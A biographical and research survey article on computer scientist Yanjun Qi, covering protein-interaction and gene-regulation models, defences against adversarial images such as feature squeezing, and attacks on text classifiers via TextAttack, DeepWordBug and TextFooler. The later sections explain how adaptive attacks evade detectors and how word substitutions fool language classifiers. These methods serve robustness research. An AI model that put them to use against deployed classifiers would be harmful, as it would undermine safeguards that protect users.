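# Yanjun Qi: career and research, from protein networks to language model safety

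## Career, and machine learning for biology

Yanjun Qi, who also goes by Jane, is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Virginia and a part-time Amazon Scholar at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Her field is machine learning, in which a program learns rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. She began with biology, studying which proteins in a cell bind to each other and which genes are active. From the mid-2010s she and her students also studied how attackers can fool machine learning systems. Since 2022 much of her work has been on safeguards for large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

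Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several categories, such as toxic or benign. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Robustness is a model's resistance to adversarial examples.

### Career

Qi studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where she finished a combined bachelor's and master's programme in 2001. A homework assignment on recognising written characters first interested her in machine learning, according to *Computer Scientist Translates Data into Impact* (2015), a profile from the University of Virginia's news service. She received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in May 2008, with a thesis on protein interaction networks. Qi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists Ziv Bar-Joseph and Judith Klein-Seetharaman as her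 advisers.

From July 2008 to August 2013 she worked at NEC Labs America, an industrial laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey. She joined partly to work with Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. She published with Jason Weston and Ronan Collobert, two of her closest co-authors there, on labelling text when little of the training data is labelled. She also worked on sentiment in online reviews with Dmitriy Bespalov, who later co-authored her Amazon research on toxic text.

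She joined the University of Virginia as an assistant professor in August 2013, won a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation in 2015 and received tenure in August 2019. She spent 2021 as a Data Scholar at the National Institutes of Health, in its institute on aging. In January 2022 she went on leave from Virginia to join AWS as a principal applied scientist, and became a senior manager there. She moved to the part-time Amazon Scholar role in February 2025.

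Qi kept her Virginia post when she joined Amazon. She taught a graduate seminar on generative AI at the university in spring 2024, while she was at AWS, and took on a new doctoral student in June 2025. In April 2026 the medical school's directory, the University of Virginia's *Yanjun Qi*, still listed her primary appointment as associate professor of computer science. The profile page of one Virginia centre, also titled *Yanjun Qi*, marks her name "Past", but its text still describes her as a tenured associate professor at the university, so the label most likely refers to her tie with that centre. Her homepage gives the year of her tenure as 2029, which must be a slip for 2019.

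In the 2015 profile, Qi told the University of Virginia, "My research is motivated by the problems posed by a specific application." She said she treated each application as a chance to develop methods that would also work on similar data. She also wanted the applications themselves to be important, and was turning increasingly to medicine. Virginia appealed to her because its School of Medicine was close by and its computer science department was strong in sensors and in privacy and security. The security group became important to her later work.

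### Protein interactions from many weak clues

Proteins do much of their work in groups, so knowing which proteins interact helps biologists guess what an unfamiliar protein does. By the early 2000s, large-scale screens in yeast had proposed about 80,000 interactions, but more than one method supported only about 2,400 of them. Trusting only the overlap between screens reduced false positives but recovered less than 3% of known interactions.

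Several groups therefore tried to combine the direct experiments with indirect evidence. For example, two proteins are somewhat more likely to interact if their genes switch on at the same times, or if both sit in the same part of the cell. Each clue is weak evidence alone, but a classifier can learn how to weigh them together. Because each group had used its own data, method and definition of an interaction, nobody could tell which choices mattered. In *Evaluation of Different Biological Data and Computational Classification Methods*, Qi, Bar-Joseph and Klein-Seetharaman (2006) set out to compare them on equal terms.

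They described each pair of yeast proteins with 162 features from 17 kinds of sources. They took the correct answers from three reference databases, each with a different definition of interaction: physical contact (2,865 pairs), belonging to the same protein complex (8,236 pairs) and belonging to the same biological pathway (38,961 pairs). They then tested six kinds of classifiers on each of the three tasks, with two ways of encoding the features, for a total of 36 combinations.

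Negative examples were hard to find because biologists rarely publish proof that two proteins do not interact. The team used random pairs instead, reasoning that only about one pair in several hundred interacts, so over 99% of a random sample would be truly negative. They used 600 negatives for every positive. At that ratio, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 99.8% of the time, so accuracy was useless as a measure of performance.

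The random forest did best overall, ranking first or second with every combination of features. A random forest consists of many decision trees (200 in this study), each of which applies a series of tests to the features. Each test uses a feature chosen from a small random subset, so the trees differ, and the forest's classification is the majority vote. In a 2005 paper, the same three researchers had combined a random forest with a nearest-neighbour method. They ran protein pairs down the trees, counted two pairs as similar when they often reached the same leaves, and classified a new pair by its most similar neighbours. They used the plain forest for the 2006 analysis of features.

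In that analysis, gene expression, meaning how active each gene is under various conditions, was the most important feature on all three tasks. The yeast two-hybrid screen, an experiment designed to detect interactions directly, never ranked among the top features. This may be partly because two-hybrid data existed for only 3.9% of pairs, compared with 88.9% for gene expression. A feature that is nearly always missing cannot help much across a whole dataset, however good it is where it exists.

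### HIV and human proteins

At NEC, Qi worked on predicting protein interactions between HIV and humans, where far fewer interactions were reliably known. HIV has so few proteins that it depends on those of the human cell, and knowing which ones it binds could help identify drug targets. In *Semi-Supervised Multi-task Learning for Predicting Interactions between HIV-1 and Human Proteins* (2010), Qi, Tastan and colleagues considered 17 viral proteins and 20,873 human ones, or about 355,000 possible pairs, with 18 features for each pair.

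HIV specialists had looked at 361 candidate pairs and marked 158 as real interactions. A public database held about 2,100 more, extracted from the scientific literature, but their quality varied. Some entries carried a keyword such as "binds", which suggests physical contact, while others had only a keyword such as "up-regulates", which may not involve contact. The team called these database entries partial positives. Discarding them would waste most of the evidence, but treating them like the experts' labels would train the model on some wrong labels.

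Their solution was to train one neural network on two tasks at once. The main task used only the expert labels. A second, auxiliary task used the partial positives and shared the network's layers, so that whatever it learned about useful features also shaped the main classifier. Training alternated between a small correction for the main task and one for the auxiliary task, the latter scaled by a factor λ that sets how much the weaker evidence counts. The team tried three auxiliary tasks:

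- **Classification:** separate partial positives from negatives.
- **Ranking:** give a partial positive a higher score than a negative, without committing to a definite "yes".
- **Embedding:** place partial positives near each other in the network's output space, and push negatives away from them.

They compared these with a random forest, the best earlier method for this problem, and with an ordinary network, each with and without the partial positives as extra training data. In the table below, average precision is the share of correct answers among the model's top-ranked pairs, averaged over longer and longer lists. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

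| Model | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.135 | 0.893 |
| Random forest with partial positives | 0.213 | 0.896 |
| Network | 0.197 | 0.859 |
| Network with partial positives | 0.210 | 0.893 |
| Network with auxiliary classification | 0.263 | 0.905 |
| Network with auxiliary ranking | 0.268 | 0.919 |
| Network with auxiliary embedding | 0.277 | 0.908 |

Average precision is the more informative column, because a biologist will test only the top of the list. For the random forest, adding the weaker labels produced much of the available gain. The auxiliary task added another 0.05 to 0.07 over the simpler ways of using the same data.

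The model predicted 2,434 interactions, 2,172 of them new. To check these predictions, Qi and colleagues compared the 721 human genes involved with two independent lists. Sixty-one were among 316 genes whose proteins other researchers had found in HIV particles, and 72 were among 1,049 genes from four screens that silenced human genes to see which ones the virus needs. If 721 genes were drawn at random, about 11 and 36 would match. The overlap is clearly better than chance, but a match between genes cannot confirm that a particular viral protein binds a particular human one.

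### DeepChrome

At Virginia, Qi's group moved from proteins to gene regulation. A liver cell and a neuron carry the same DNA but differ because different genes are switched on in each. Which genes are on depends partly on how the DNA is packaged. DNA winds around proteins called histones, and small chemical changes to the histones, called marks, can open up a stretch of DNA or close it off. Unlike mutations, marks are potentially reversible, so they are interesting targets for cancer drugs.

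In *DeepChrome*, Singh, Lanchantin and colleagues (2016) set out to predict from the marks alone whether a gene's activity is high or low, with "high" meaning above the median for that cell type. They used data on 56 human cell types from the Roadmap Epigenome Project, a public repository. For each gene, they divided the 10,000 DNA letters around the point where the cell starts to copy it into 100 bins and recorded the strength of five marks in each bin, which gave a table of 5 rows and 100 columns. They used a third of the 19,802 genes for training, a third for tuning the model and a third for the final test.

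DeepChrome is a convolutional neural network, a design that had already worked well on images. It has 50 filters, each a pattern of weights that covers ten bins at a time as it slides along the region and gives a high value where the marks match the pattern. The network sets negative values to zero, keeps only the largest value in each group of five neighbouring positions, and passes the result to two ordinary layers that produce the answer. Researchers do not have to specify in advance which bins or combinations of marks to use.

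DeepChrome's average AUC across the 56 cell types was 0.80. A support vector machine, a standard older classifier, reached 0.75 when it used the single best bin, and a random forest reached only 0.59, which is surprisingly low for the method that had led the 2006 comparison. But the test was uneven, because Singh and colleagues followed the earlier studies in giving the older classifiers selected bins, while DeepChrome had the whole table. The results therefore show the value of using all the bins in one model, but are weaker evidence that the convolutional design itself was responsible.

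To see what the network had learned, the team ran the training process in reverse. They froze the network $f$ and adjusted an artificial input $X$ until it became the ideal example of a chosen class $c$, high or low:

$$\min_X \; L(f(X), c) + \lambda \lVert X \rVert_2^2$$

The first term measures how far the network's output is from $c$, and the second keeps the values in $X$ from growing without limit. For low activity, the ideal input combined two repressive marks in 50 of the 56 cell types. Biologists had recently reported that these two marks work together to silence genes, and the team said no earlier computational study had found the combination. However, the method produces only one picture for each class, so it cannot explain the network's prediction for a particular gene.

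### AttentiveChrome and explanations for single genes

The successor, AttentiveChrome, was meant to supply that explanation along with the prediction. In *Attend and Predict*, Singh, Lanchantin and colleagues (2017) replaced the convolutional filters with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a summary of the earlier steps. Each of the five marks has its own LSTM, which runs along the 100 bins in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each bin $t$.

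A mechanism called attention then decides how much each bin counts. It turns the vectors into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to blend the bins into a single summary $m$ of that mark:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(W h_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{100} \exp(W h_i)}, \qquad m = \sum_{t=1}^{100} \alpha_t h_t$$

The model learns $W$ during training, along with its other parameters. A second LSTM takes the five summaries, and a second round of attention gives each mark a weight. A biologist can then see which marks counted most in the prediction for any one gene, and at which positions.

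The gain in accuracy was small. Mean AUC rose from 0.801 for DeepChrome to 0.812 for the full model, with an improvement in 49 of the 56 cell types. An LSTM without attention reached 0.805, and a version with attention over the bins alone reached a slightly higher 0.813. The authors still recommended the full model because it provides the second set of weights.

They tested the explanations against a sixth mark, H3K27ac, which appears in active regions and which the model had never received as input. In three cell types, the attention weights for the mark typical of gene starts correlated at 0.85 to 0.90 with the measured H3K27ac signal. Two standard techniques for explaining neural networks, applied to DeepChrome, stayed below 0.23. This is good evidence that the weights fall in sensible places on average, but weaker evidence for explanations of single genes. The comparison used the average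 H3K27ac signal over all active genes, so any method that put its weight near the start of the gene would have scored well. The main support for the gene-level claim is one worked example, PAX5, a gene that turns on as stem cells become blood cells. The weight on a repressive mark was high where the gene was off and fell where it was on, in line with earlier laboratory work.

Other researchers took up the task. *Learning the histone codes with large genomic windows and three-dimensional chromatin interactions* (2022) introduced Chromoformer, a model that outperformed DeepChrome and AttentiveChrome. It also credited the DeepChrome paper with the high-or-low formulation that many later studies adopted, though the DeepChrome team had taken the median cut-off from a 2011 study by Chao Cheng and colleagues. A review, *Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning Algorithms for Epigenetic Sequence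 Analysis* (2025), lists several more successors, including ConvChrome, TransferChrome and TransformerChrome.

### Students

Ritambhara Singh, the first author of both papers, was Qi's first doctoral student at Virginia and by August 2025 was a tenured associate professor at Brown University. Jack Lanchantin, who worked on both models and wrote a series of papers on DNA sequences, became a researcher at Meta. Zeming Lin wrote his undergraduate and master's theses with Qi. His work with her included a network for predicting protein structure from sequence, and he later founded EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins. By August 2025, six students had finished doctorates with Qi, of whom two became university faculty and four went into industry.

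John Morris and Eli Lifland, two of her undergraduates in 2019 and 2020, worked on TextAttack, the group's software for attacking language classifiers. Lifland later joined the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Qi and the Virginia security researcher David Evans jointly supervised Weilin Xu, who developed a defence called feature squeezing. Xu defended his dissertation on the robustness of neural networks in April 2019, as Qi notes in *What's New*, and took a research job at Intel.

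## Defending image and malware classifiers against altered inputs

Qi first studied attacks on classifiers with David Evans and their doctoral student Weilin Xu. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) found that altered versions of all 500 malicious PDF files in their study could get past two machine learning classifiers while remaining malicious. This cast doubt on classifiers that rely on superficial features of a file. The three then turned to defending image classifiers, the area where researchers had studied adversarial examples most.

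### Feature squeezing

An image file holds more detail than people need to recognise what it shows. For example, a greyscale pixel can take 256 values, but a handwritten digit is just as legible in pure black and white. An attacker can use the extra detail to make changes that a person would overlook but that alter the model's answer. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed removing some of this detail and checking whether the model's answer changed. Xu presented the work at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in San Diego in February 2018.

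The defence leaves the model itself alone. It makes a simplified copy of each input, runs the model on both versions and compares the predictions. For an ordinary image the two should be nearly the same. For an adversarial example, the simplification often wipes out the alteration, so the prediction for the copy moves back towards the correct class and the two disagree. The team used three kinds of simplification, which they called squeezers:

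- **Colour depth reduction** rounds each pixel to one of fewer values. With only black (0) and white (1) available, a change from 0.1 to 0.4 disappears in the rounding.
- **Median smoothing** replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated specks.
- **Non-local smoothing** finds similar patches across a wider area of the image and averages them, so that noise cancels out while edges remain.

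A single squeezer is not enough because attacks alter images in different ways. On handwritten digits, rounding each pixel to black or white restored the right answer for every image from an attack that spreads small changes over many pixels, but for none from an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Median smoothing worked better against the second attack.

To compare predictions, let $g(x)$ be the model's list of probabilities for input $x$, one for each class, and let $x_{\text{sq}}$ be the squeezed copy. The score is the $L_1$ distance between the two lists, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

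$$\text{score} = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{sq}}) \rVert_1 = \sum_i \left| g_i(x) - g_i(x_{\text{sq}}) \right|$$

The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when squeezing moves all of the predicted probability from one class to another. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score because the defender cannot know which attack to expect.

The table below gives invented probabilities for two images. The first is an ordinary photograph of a cat, and the second is a photograph of a cat that an attacker has altered so that the model labels it "dog".

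| Image | Version | Cat | Dog | Frog | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
| | Squeezed | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08 |
| Altered | Original | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | |
| | Squeezed | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 + 0.77 + 0.02 = 1.54 |

With a threshold of 1.1, also invented, the detector would accept the first image and flag the second.

The team set the real threshold using only legitimate images, choosing a value that no more than 5% of their scores exceeded. This takes little computation and does not tie the threshold to any particular attack. The choice of squeezers was less independent of the attacks, because the team tried several combinations on each dataset and reported the one that did best across them.

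### Detection rates

The tests used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The team ran up to eleven attacks on 100 images from each collection and added an equal number of legitimate images. They used half of the resulting set to choose the threshold and the other half to test the detector. The detection rate counts only adversarial examples that had fooled the model.

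| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Colour depth, median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | All three | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The paper describes the false positive rates as around 5%, but on ImageNet the detector flagged about one legitimate image in twelve. Detection rates also varied more between attacks than the averages show. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each version of the Carlini/Wagner attacks, then the most effective known. It caught only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, an older and much simpler attack. Xu and colleagues suspected that the older attack escaped detection because it makes larger changes, while their squeezers suit small ones.

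False alarms matter because most inputs to a real system are legitimate. If 10 of every 10,000 images were successful adversarial examples, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch eight or nine of them and raise about 490 false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. When the team cut the false positive rate to 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10, to match a rival detector called MagNet, detection rates fell to 79% on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10, compared with MagNet's 96% and 50%.

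Because squeezing changes only the input, it can also be added to a model that already has another defence. The team combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary data. When MNIST images were altered by up to 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, an adversarially trained model classified 15% of them correctly. An ordinary model with black-and-white rounding scored 88%, and the combination scored 94%. The comparison favours rounding, because the adversarially trained model had trained on alterations of at most 0.3 and the attacker did not know about the rounding.

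### Attackers who know the defence

The same limit applies to all the detection rates above. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) distinguished a static adversary, who uses existing attacks without knowing the defence, from an adaptive one, who knows the defence and can design an attack around it (an adaptive attack).

Warren He and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They tried three combinations, including an earlier version of feature squeezing, and adaptive attacks defeated all three with small alterations. The combined squeezing detector was at best marginally stronger than colour depth reduction alone. In the combination of three unrelated detectors, inputs designed to fool one often fooled the others too, which helps explain why adding detectors gained so little.

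The two teams exchanged code, and Xu and colleagues ran the adaptive attack against their updated MNIST detector, which had a much stricter threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer counted, and on 24% to 44% when the attacker needed a particular wrong answer. They argued that these figures measured robustness poorly, because the attack could change pixels without limit and many of the resulting images were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. With changes capped at 0.3 per pixel, success fell to 1% or less. Randomly varying the rounding cut the uncapped success rate from 68% to 17%, but it rose to about 47% once the attacker allowed for the randomness. They concluded that feature squeezing is "not immune to adversarial adaptation" but makes the attacker's task considerably harder.

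The 1% figure may be too low, because the team obtained it by trimming the output of an attack that was not designed for the cap. An attack that respected the cap from the start might do better. The team also tested adaptive attacks only on MNIST, the easiest of the three datasets to defend. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, then showed that existing attacks at stronger settings got past the published MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors nearly every time.

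The original detection rates are therefore good evidence that simple preprocessing that requires little computation disrupts many alterations not designed to withstand it. Such preprocessing has some value against attackers who reuse standard tools. But an operator cannot use the rates to determine what share of attacks a deployed detector would stop, because attackers can choose their method after learning about the defence. Evans had made a similar point about the whole field in August 2017, in a comment to *The Register* reproduced on UVASRG, his research group's blog. He said that the effectiveness of defences "is mostly judged against particular known attacks".

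Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt high detection rates. Suppose a detector is reliable against every alteration up to some size $\epsilon$, meaning that it either rejects the altered input or classifies it correctly. One can then build a classifier that withstands every alteration up to $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting anything:

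1. If the detector accepts the input, give the detector's answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance $\epsilon/2$ for another input that it accepts, and give the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds because the unaltered original lies within the search distance. Whatever it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where the detector's accepted answers are correct by assumption. The search would take far too long to be practical, but it lets detectors be compared with ordinary classifiers. If the ImageNet results for feature squeezing held against all attacks, they would imply a classifier with at least 67% accuracy on altered images, when the best available reached 54%. Xu and colleagues had not claimed that their defense was that strong. Twelve of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined implied a similar improvement, and his main explanation was that most of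 the detectors' designers had tested only against fixed attacks.

Researchers have since come to expect adaptive testing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that, despite a great deal of work, few defences had withstood adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences and accepted that some of the underlying techniques might still help, but argued that only a strong adaptive evaluation could show this. Xu moved towards defences with mathematical guarantees. The last part of his dissertation combined simple preprocessing with training methods that make a model's robustness provable, according to *Weilin’s PhD Defense* (2019), a page from Qi's research group, QData.

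### A theory of robustness

Feature squeezing rests on the idea that models respond to details that people ignore. Qi developed that idea into a theory with Beilun Wang and Ji Gao, and they presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) objected that the usual definition of an adversarial example measures changes to the raw input, such as its pixel values. They argued that what matters is how large the change seems to the oracle, their term for whoever decides the correct answer, which for images is usually a person.

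In the theory, the model $M$ and the judge $J$ each extract features from the input and then make a simple decision based on those features. Each also has its own measure of the distance between two inputs' features, written $D_M(x, x')$ for the model and $D_J(x, x')$ for the judge. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example of $x$ if $D_J(x, x')$ is very small and the judge puts both inputs in the same class, but the model puts them in different classes.

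A model is strongly robust if this almost never happens:

$$P\big(M(x) = M(x') \,\big|\, J(x) = J(x'),\; D_J(x, x') < \delta_J\big) > 1 - \eta$$

Here $\delta_J$ sets how close two inputs must be by the judge's measure, and $\eta$ is a small tolerance for failure. The definition requires consistency but not accuracy, so a model that answers "cat" to every input is strongly robust even though it is useless.

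The main theorem covers models that are continuous almost everywhere, which means that, outside a negligible set of inputs, a small enough change in the model's features leaves its answer the same. According to the theorem, such a model is strongly robust if and only if

$$D_J(x, x') < \delta_J \;\Rightarrow\; D_M(x, x') < \delta_M$$

for all pairs of inputs, where $\delta_M$ is a small distance in the model's feature space. In other words, any two inputs that are close for the judge must also be close for the model.

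One irrelevant feature is enough to break this condition. Suppose that the judge uses a single feature $a$ and answers "yes" when $a > 0$, while the model also uses a second feature $b$ and answers "yes" when $a + b > 0$. In ordinary data the two features rise and fall together, so typical inputs are $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$, which the model classifies correctly. If an attacker changes $(2, 2)$ to $(2, -3)$, the sum becomes $-1$ and the model switches to "no". The judge still answers "yes" because $a$ is still 2, and the distance between the two inputs, measured by the judge's feature, is zero. Ordinary test data would never reveal the problem because it contains no inputs where $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs.

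Wang and colleagues gave this as the reason for the 2016 malware result: both PDF classifiers used many features that had nothing to do with whether a file was malicious. They also used it to explain why one adversarial example often fools several neural networks, since different networks may pick up similar unnecessary features. In their analysis, robustness and accuracy depend on how the model's features compare with the judge's:

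| The model uses | Strongly robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| All the judge's features and nothing else | Yes | Yes |
| All the judge's features plus unnecessary ones | No | Yes |
| Only some of the judge's features | Yes | No |
| Some of the judge's features plus unnecessary ones | No | No |

This contradicts the common belief in security work that adding features always helps. It also suggests defending a classifier by treating different values of an unnecessary feature as equivalent. Colour depth reduction does this for fine shades of colour, but any other unnecessary features remain open to attack.

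However, the "only if" half of the theorem is too strong. Its proof assumes that two inputs far apart in the model's feature space must receive different answers, which does not follow from continuity. A model could extract the irrelevant feature $b$ but give it no weight, so changing $b$ would not affect the model's answer. An unnecessary feature makes a model vulnerable only if the model's decision depends on it.

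The theory also assumes that the judge's answers contain no noise, although real people disagree and make mistakes. It assumes that the judge, like the model, extracts features and then applies a simple rule, which Wang and colleagues supported with neuroscience research on how the brain recognises objects. The simpler form of the theory also assumes that a small change in the judge's features never changes the answer, except in negligible cases. The greatest difficulty is that nobody can write down the features a person uses to recognise a cat. Most studies substitute a plain distance between pixels, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged, so for image classifiers the condition is better at explaining failures than at certifying that a model is safe. A judge is easier to find for malware, because a slow but reliable test of what a file does can serve as one.

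## Testing language classifiers with altered text

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without anyone noticing, but even the smallest change to a sentence is visible. It may also change the sentence's meaning, in which case a different answer from the classifier is correct. An attack on a language classifier therefore has to make the model give a wrong answer without changing the correct answer.

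Qi (2021), in *TextAttack*, a talk at the University of Virginia that April, explained the problem with a film review that calls *True Grit* "the best movie I've seen since I was a small boy". In her example, a sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, correctly labels the original as positive. She then gave several altered versions:

| Original words | Altered words | Valid? |
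|---|---|---|
| small boy | wee lad | Yes: the meaning is the same, but the classifier now answers "negative" |
| best | worst | No: the meaning has changed |
| I was a small boy | I were boy small | No: the grammar is wrong |
| small boy | miniscule youngster | No: nobody talks like that, so a reader would be suspicious |

### Misspellings

Misspelling a word partly avoids the problem, because readers can usually still recognise it. In Qi's example, "movie" becomes "moive" and "since" becomes "snice". *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) had introduced an attack of this kind, DeepWordBug. It is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker sees only the model's output. DeepWordBug estimates how much each word matters, for example by comparing the output with and without that word, and then swaps, replaces,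 deletes or inserts letters in the most important words. Many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as "unknown", so one wrong letter could erase all the information in a word.

With up to 30 edits per text, DeepWordBug reduced accuracy across eight datasets by an average of 68% for an LSTM that read whole words and 48% for a convolutional network that read single characters. These percentages are relative to the original accuracy. On a set of news articles in four categories, for example, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%. Misspelling random words reduced the LSTM's accuracy by only 7% on average, so the attack depended on choosing the right words.

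However, the news articles averaged about 41 words, so thirty edits could misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in a typical one. Vijayaraghavan (2019) objected in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* that too many misspellings may change the meaning irreversibly. Qi herself said in the talk that such attacks are easy to defend against, since a spell-checker can correct the text before it reaches the model.

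### TextAttack

Most attacks replaced whole words instead, usually with synonyms. Qi called the research on attacks against language models "messy". She complained that many of the published examples were bad, that there was no standard software library, that comparisons between attacks gave no clear insights, and that the attacks had brought no clear benefits. Her group had published papers on the first three complaints and was preparing one on the fourth.

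The library was TextAttack, which Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, released as free software. It builds every attack from four interchangeable parts. Applied to the film review, they work like this:

- **Goal function:** decides whether the attack has succeeded. Here, any answer other than "positive" counts as success.
- **Transformation:** proposes alterations. A common choice uses a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. It might offer "wee" and "miniscule" for "small", and "lad" and "youngster" for "boy".
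- **Constraints:** reject invalid alterations. A grammar checker should catch "I were boy small", and a minimum similarity between old and new words should block "worst".
- **Search method:** decides what to try next. One method deletes each word in turn to see which deletions most reduce the model's confidence in "positive", and then replaces words in that order. If "lad" lowers the confidence but leaves the answer unchanged, the search keeps it and moves on to "small". If "wee" then tips the answer to "negative", the search stops.

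The constraints are the hardest part to get right. "Best" and "worst" appear in similar sentences, so an ordinary embedding may place them close together. Many attacks therefore use an embedding adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart, but mistakes still occur. The sample output on TextAttack's software page includes "What I significant create, I do not understand" as a variant of "What I cannot create, I do not understand". "Miniscule youngster" is even harder to catch, because it is grammatical and close in meaning to the original.

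At its release, the library contained 16 published attacks, rebuilt from shared parts. A researcher who wanted to turn an attack on classifiers into an attack on translation software only had to write a new goal function. Di Jin, who co-authored the library's paper, was also the first author of the paper on TextFooler, one of the best-known synonym attacks.

### Human judges

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined the complaint about bad examples by testing two attacks, TextFooler and the older GeneticAttack, which were both supposed to preserve meaning and grammar. TextFooler attacked BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapted to many classification tasks, and GeneticAttack attacked an LSTM.

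To test whether the attacks preserved meaning, the team randomly chose 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and paid ten online workers to judge each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The team set the pass mark at an average of 4, or "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

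A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's (38% overall). Workers trying to tell real film reviews from ones that TextFooler had altered were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In one obvious failure, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, but many readers would do the same, so the attack probably did not fool the classifier.

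The team then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search method. They raised the minimum similarity between an old word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 (the maximum is 1) and required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole sentences. They based both thresholds on surveys of what people accepted as the same meaning, and they added the grammar checker. Ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Across five datasets, the share of attacks that fooled the model fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing only the word threshold raised it to 53–87%. Much of the original attack's success had therefore depended on replacements that people did not accept as synonyms.

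Morris and colleagues concluded that language models were relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That may be too favourable to the models, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly positive. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reported that people still classified the altered texts correctly. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a parallel study of several attacks, found that most of them often produced unnatural text and did not properly preserve the correct answer. The share of genuine failures probably lies between the strict and the loose figures. The ratings are also imprecise, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the same point on the scale.

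*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) also objected that the study had not considered that some adversarial examples may arise from the constraints themselves. A similarity score usually comes from another neural network, which can also be wrong. The search keeps trying texts until one passes every check, so it tends to find texts that the checks wrongly accept. The human ratings partly answer this objection, because people judged the stricter attack's output after it passed the automatic checks.

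### Search methods and constraints

Designers of new attacks often changed the search method and the constraints together, so nobody could tell which had raised the success rate. TextFooler had reported a higher rate than GeneticAttack, for example, but it also had looser constraints. Morris and colleagues used TextAttack to separate the two effects, running each search method under both sets of constraints on 1,000 film reviews:

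| Search method | TextFooler's constraints | Stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| GeneticAttack's genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 12.0% |

GeneticAttack's search was slightly better in both cases, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. But GeneticAttack's genetic algorithm ran the target model at least 40 times as often.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, made a broader comparison. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible replacements, the number of altered versions is

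$$(T + 1)^W - 1$$

The part of the film review quoted above and the review's opening words total 14 words. Ten possible replacements for each word would give about 380 trillion versions, far too many to try. The team compared five search algorithms on three datasets, using three combinations of transformation and constraints.

The search methods that succeeded more often needed many more queries to the model. One comparison tested them against BERT on Yelp reviews, with replacements from the adjusted embedding. A greedy search that ranked words by importance succeeded on 33% of texts, with about 190 queries for each success. Beam search, which keeps the eight most promising versions at every step, succeeded on 43% with about 5,500 queries. Particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of 60 versions together, reached 47% with about 20,000. Yoo and colleagues recommended beam search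 for short texts and the greedy method for long ones or when time is limited.

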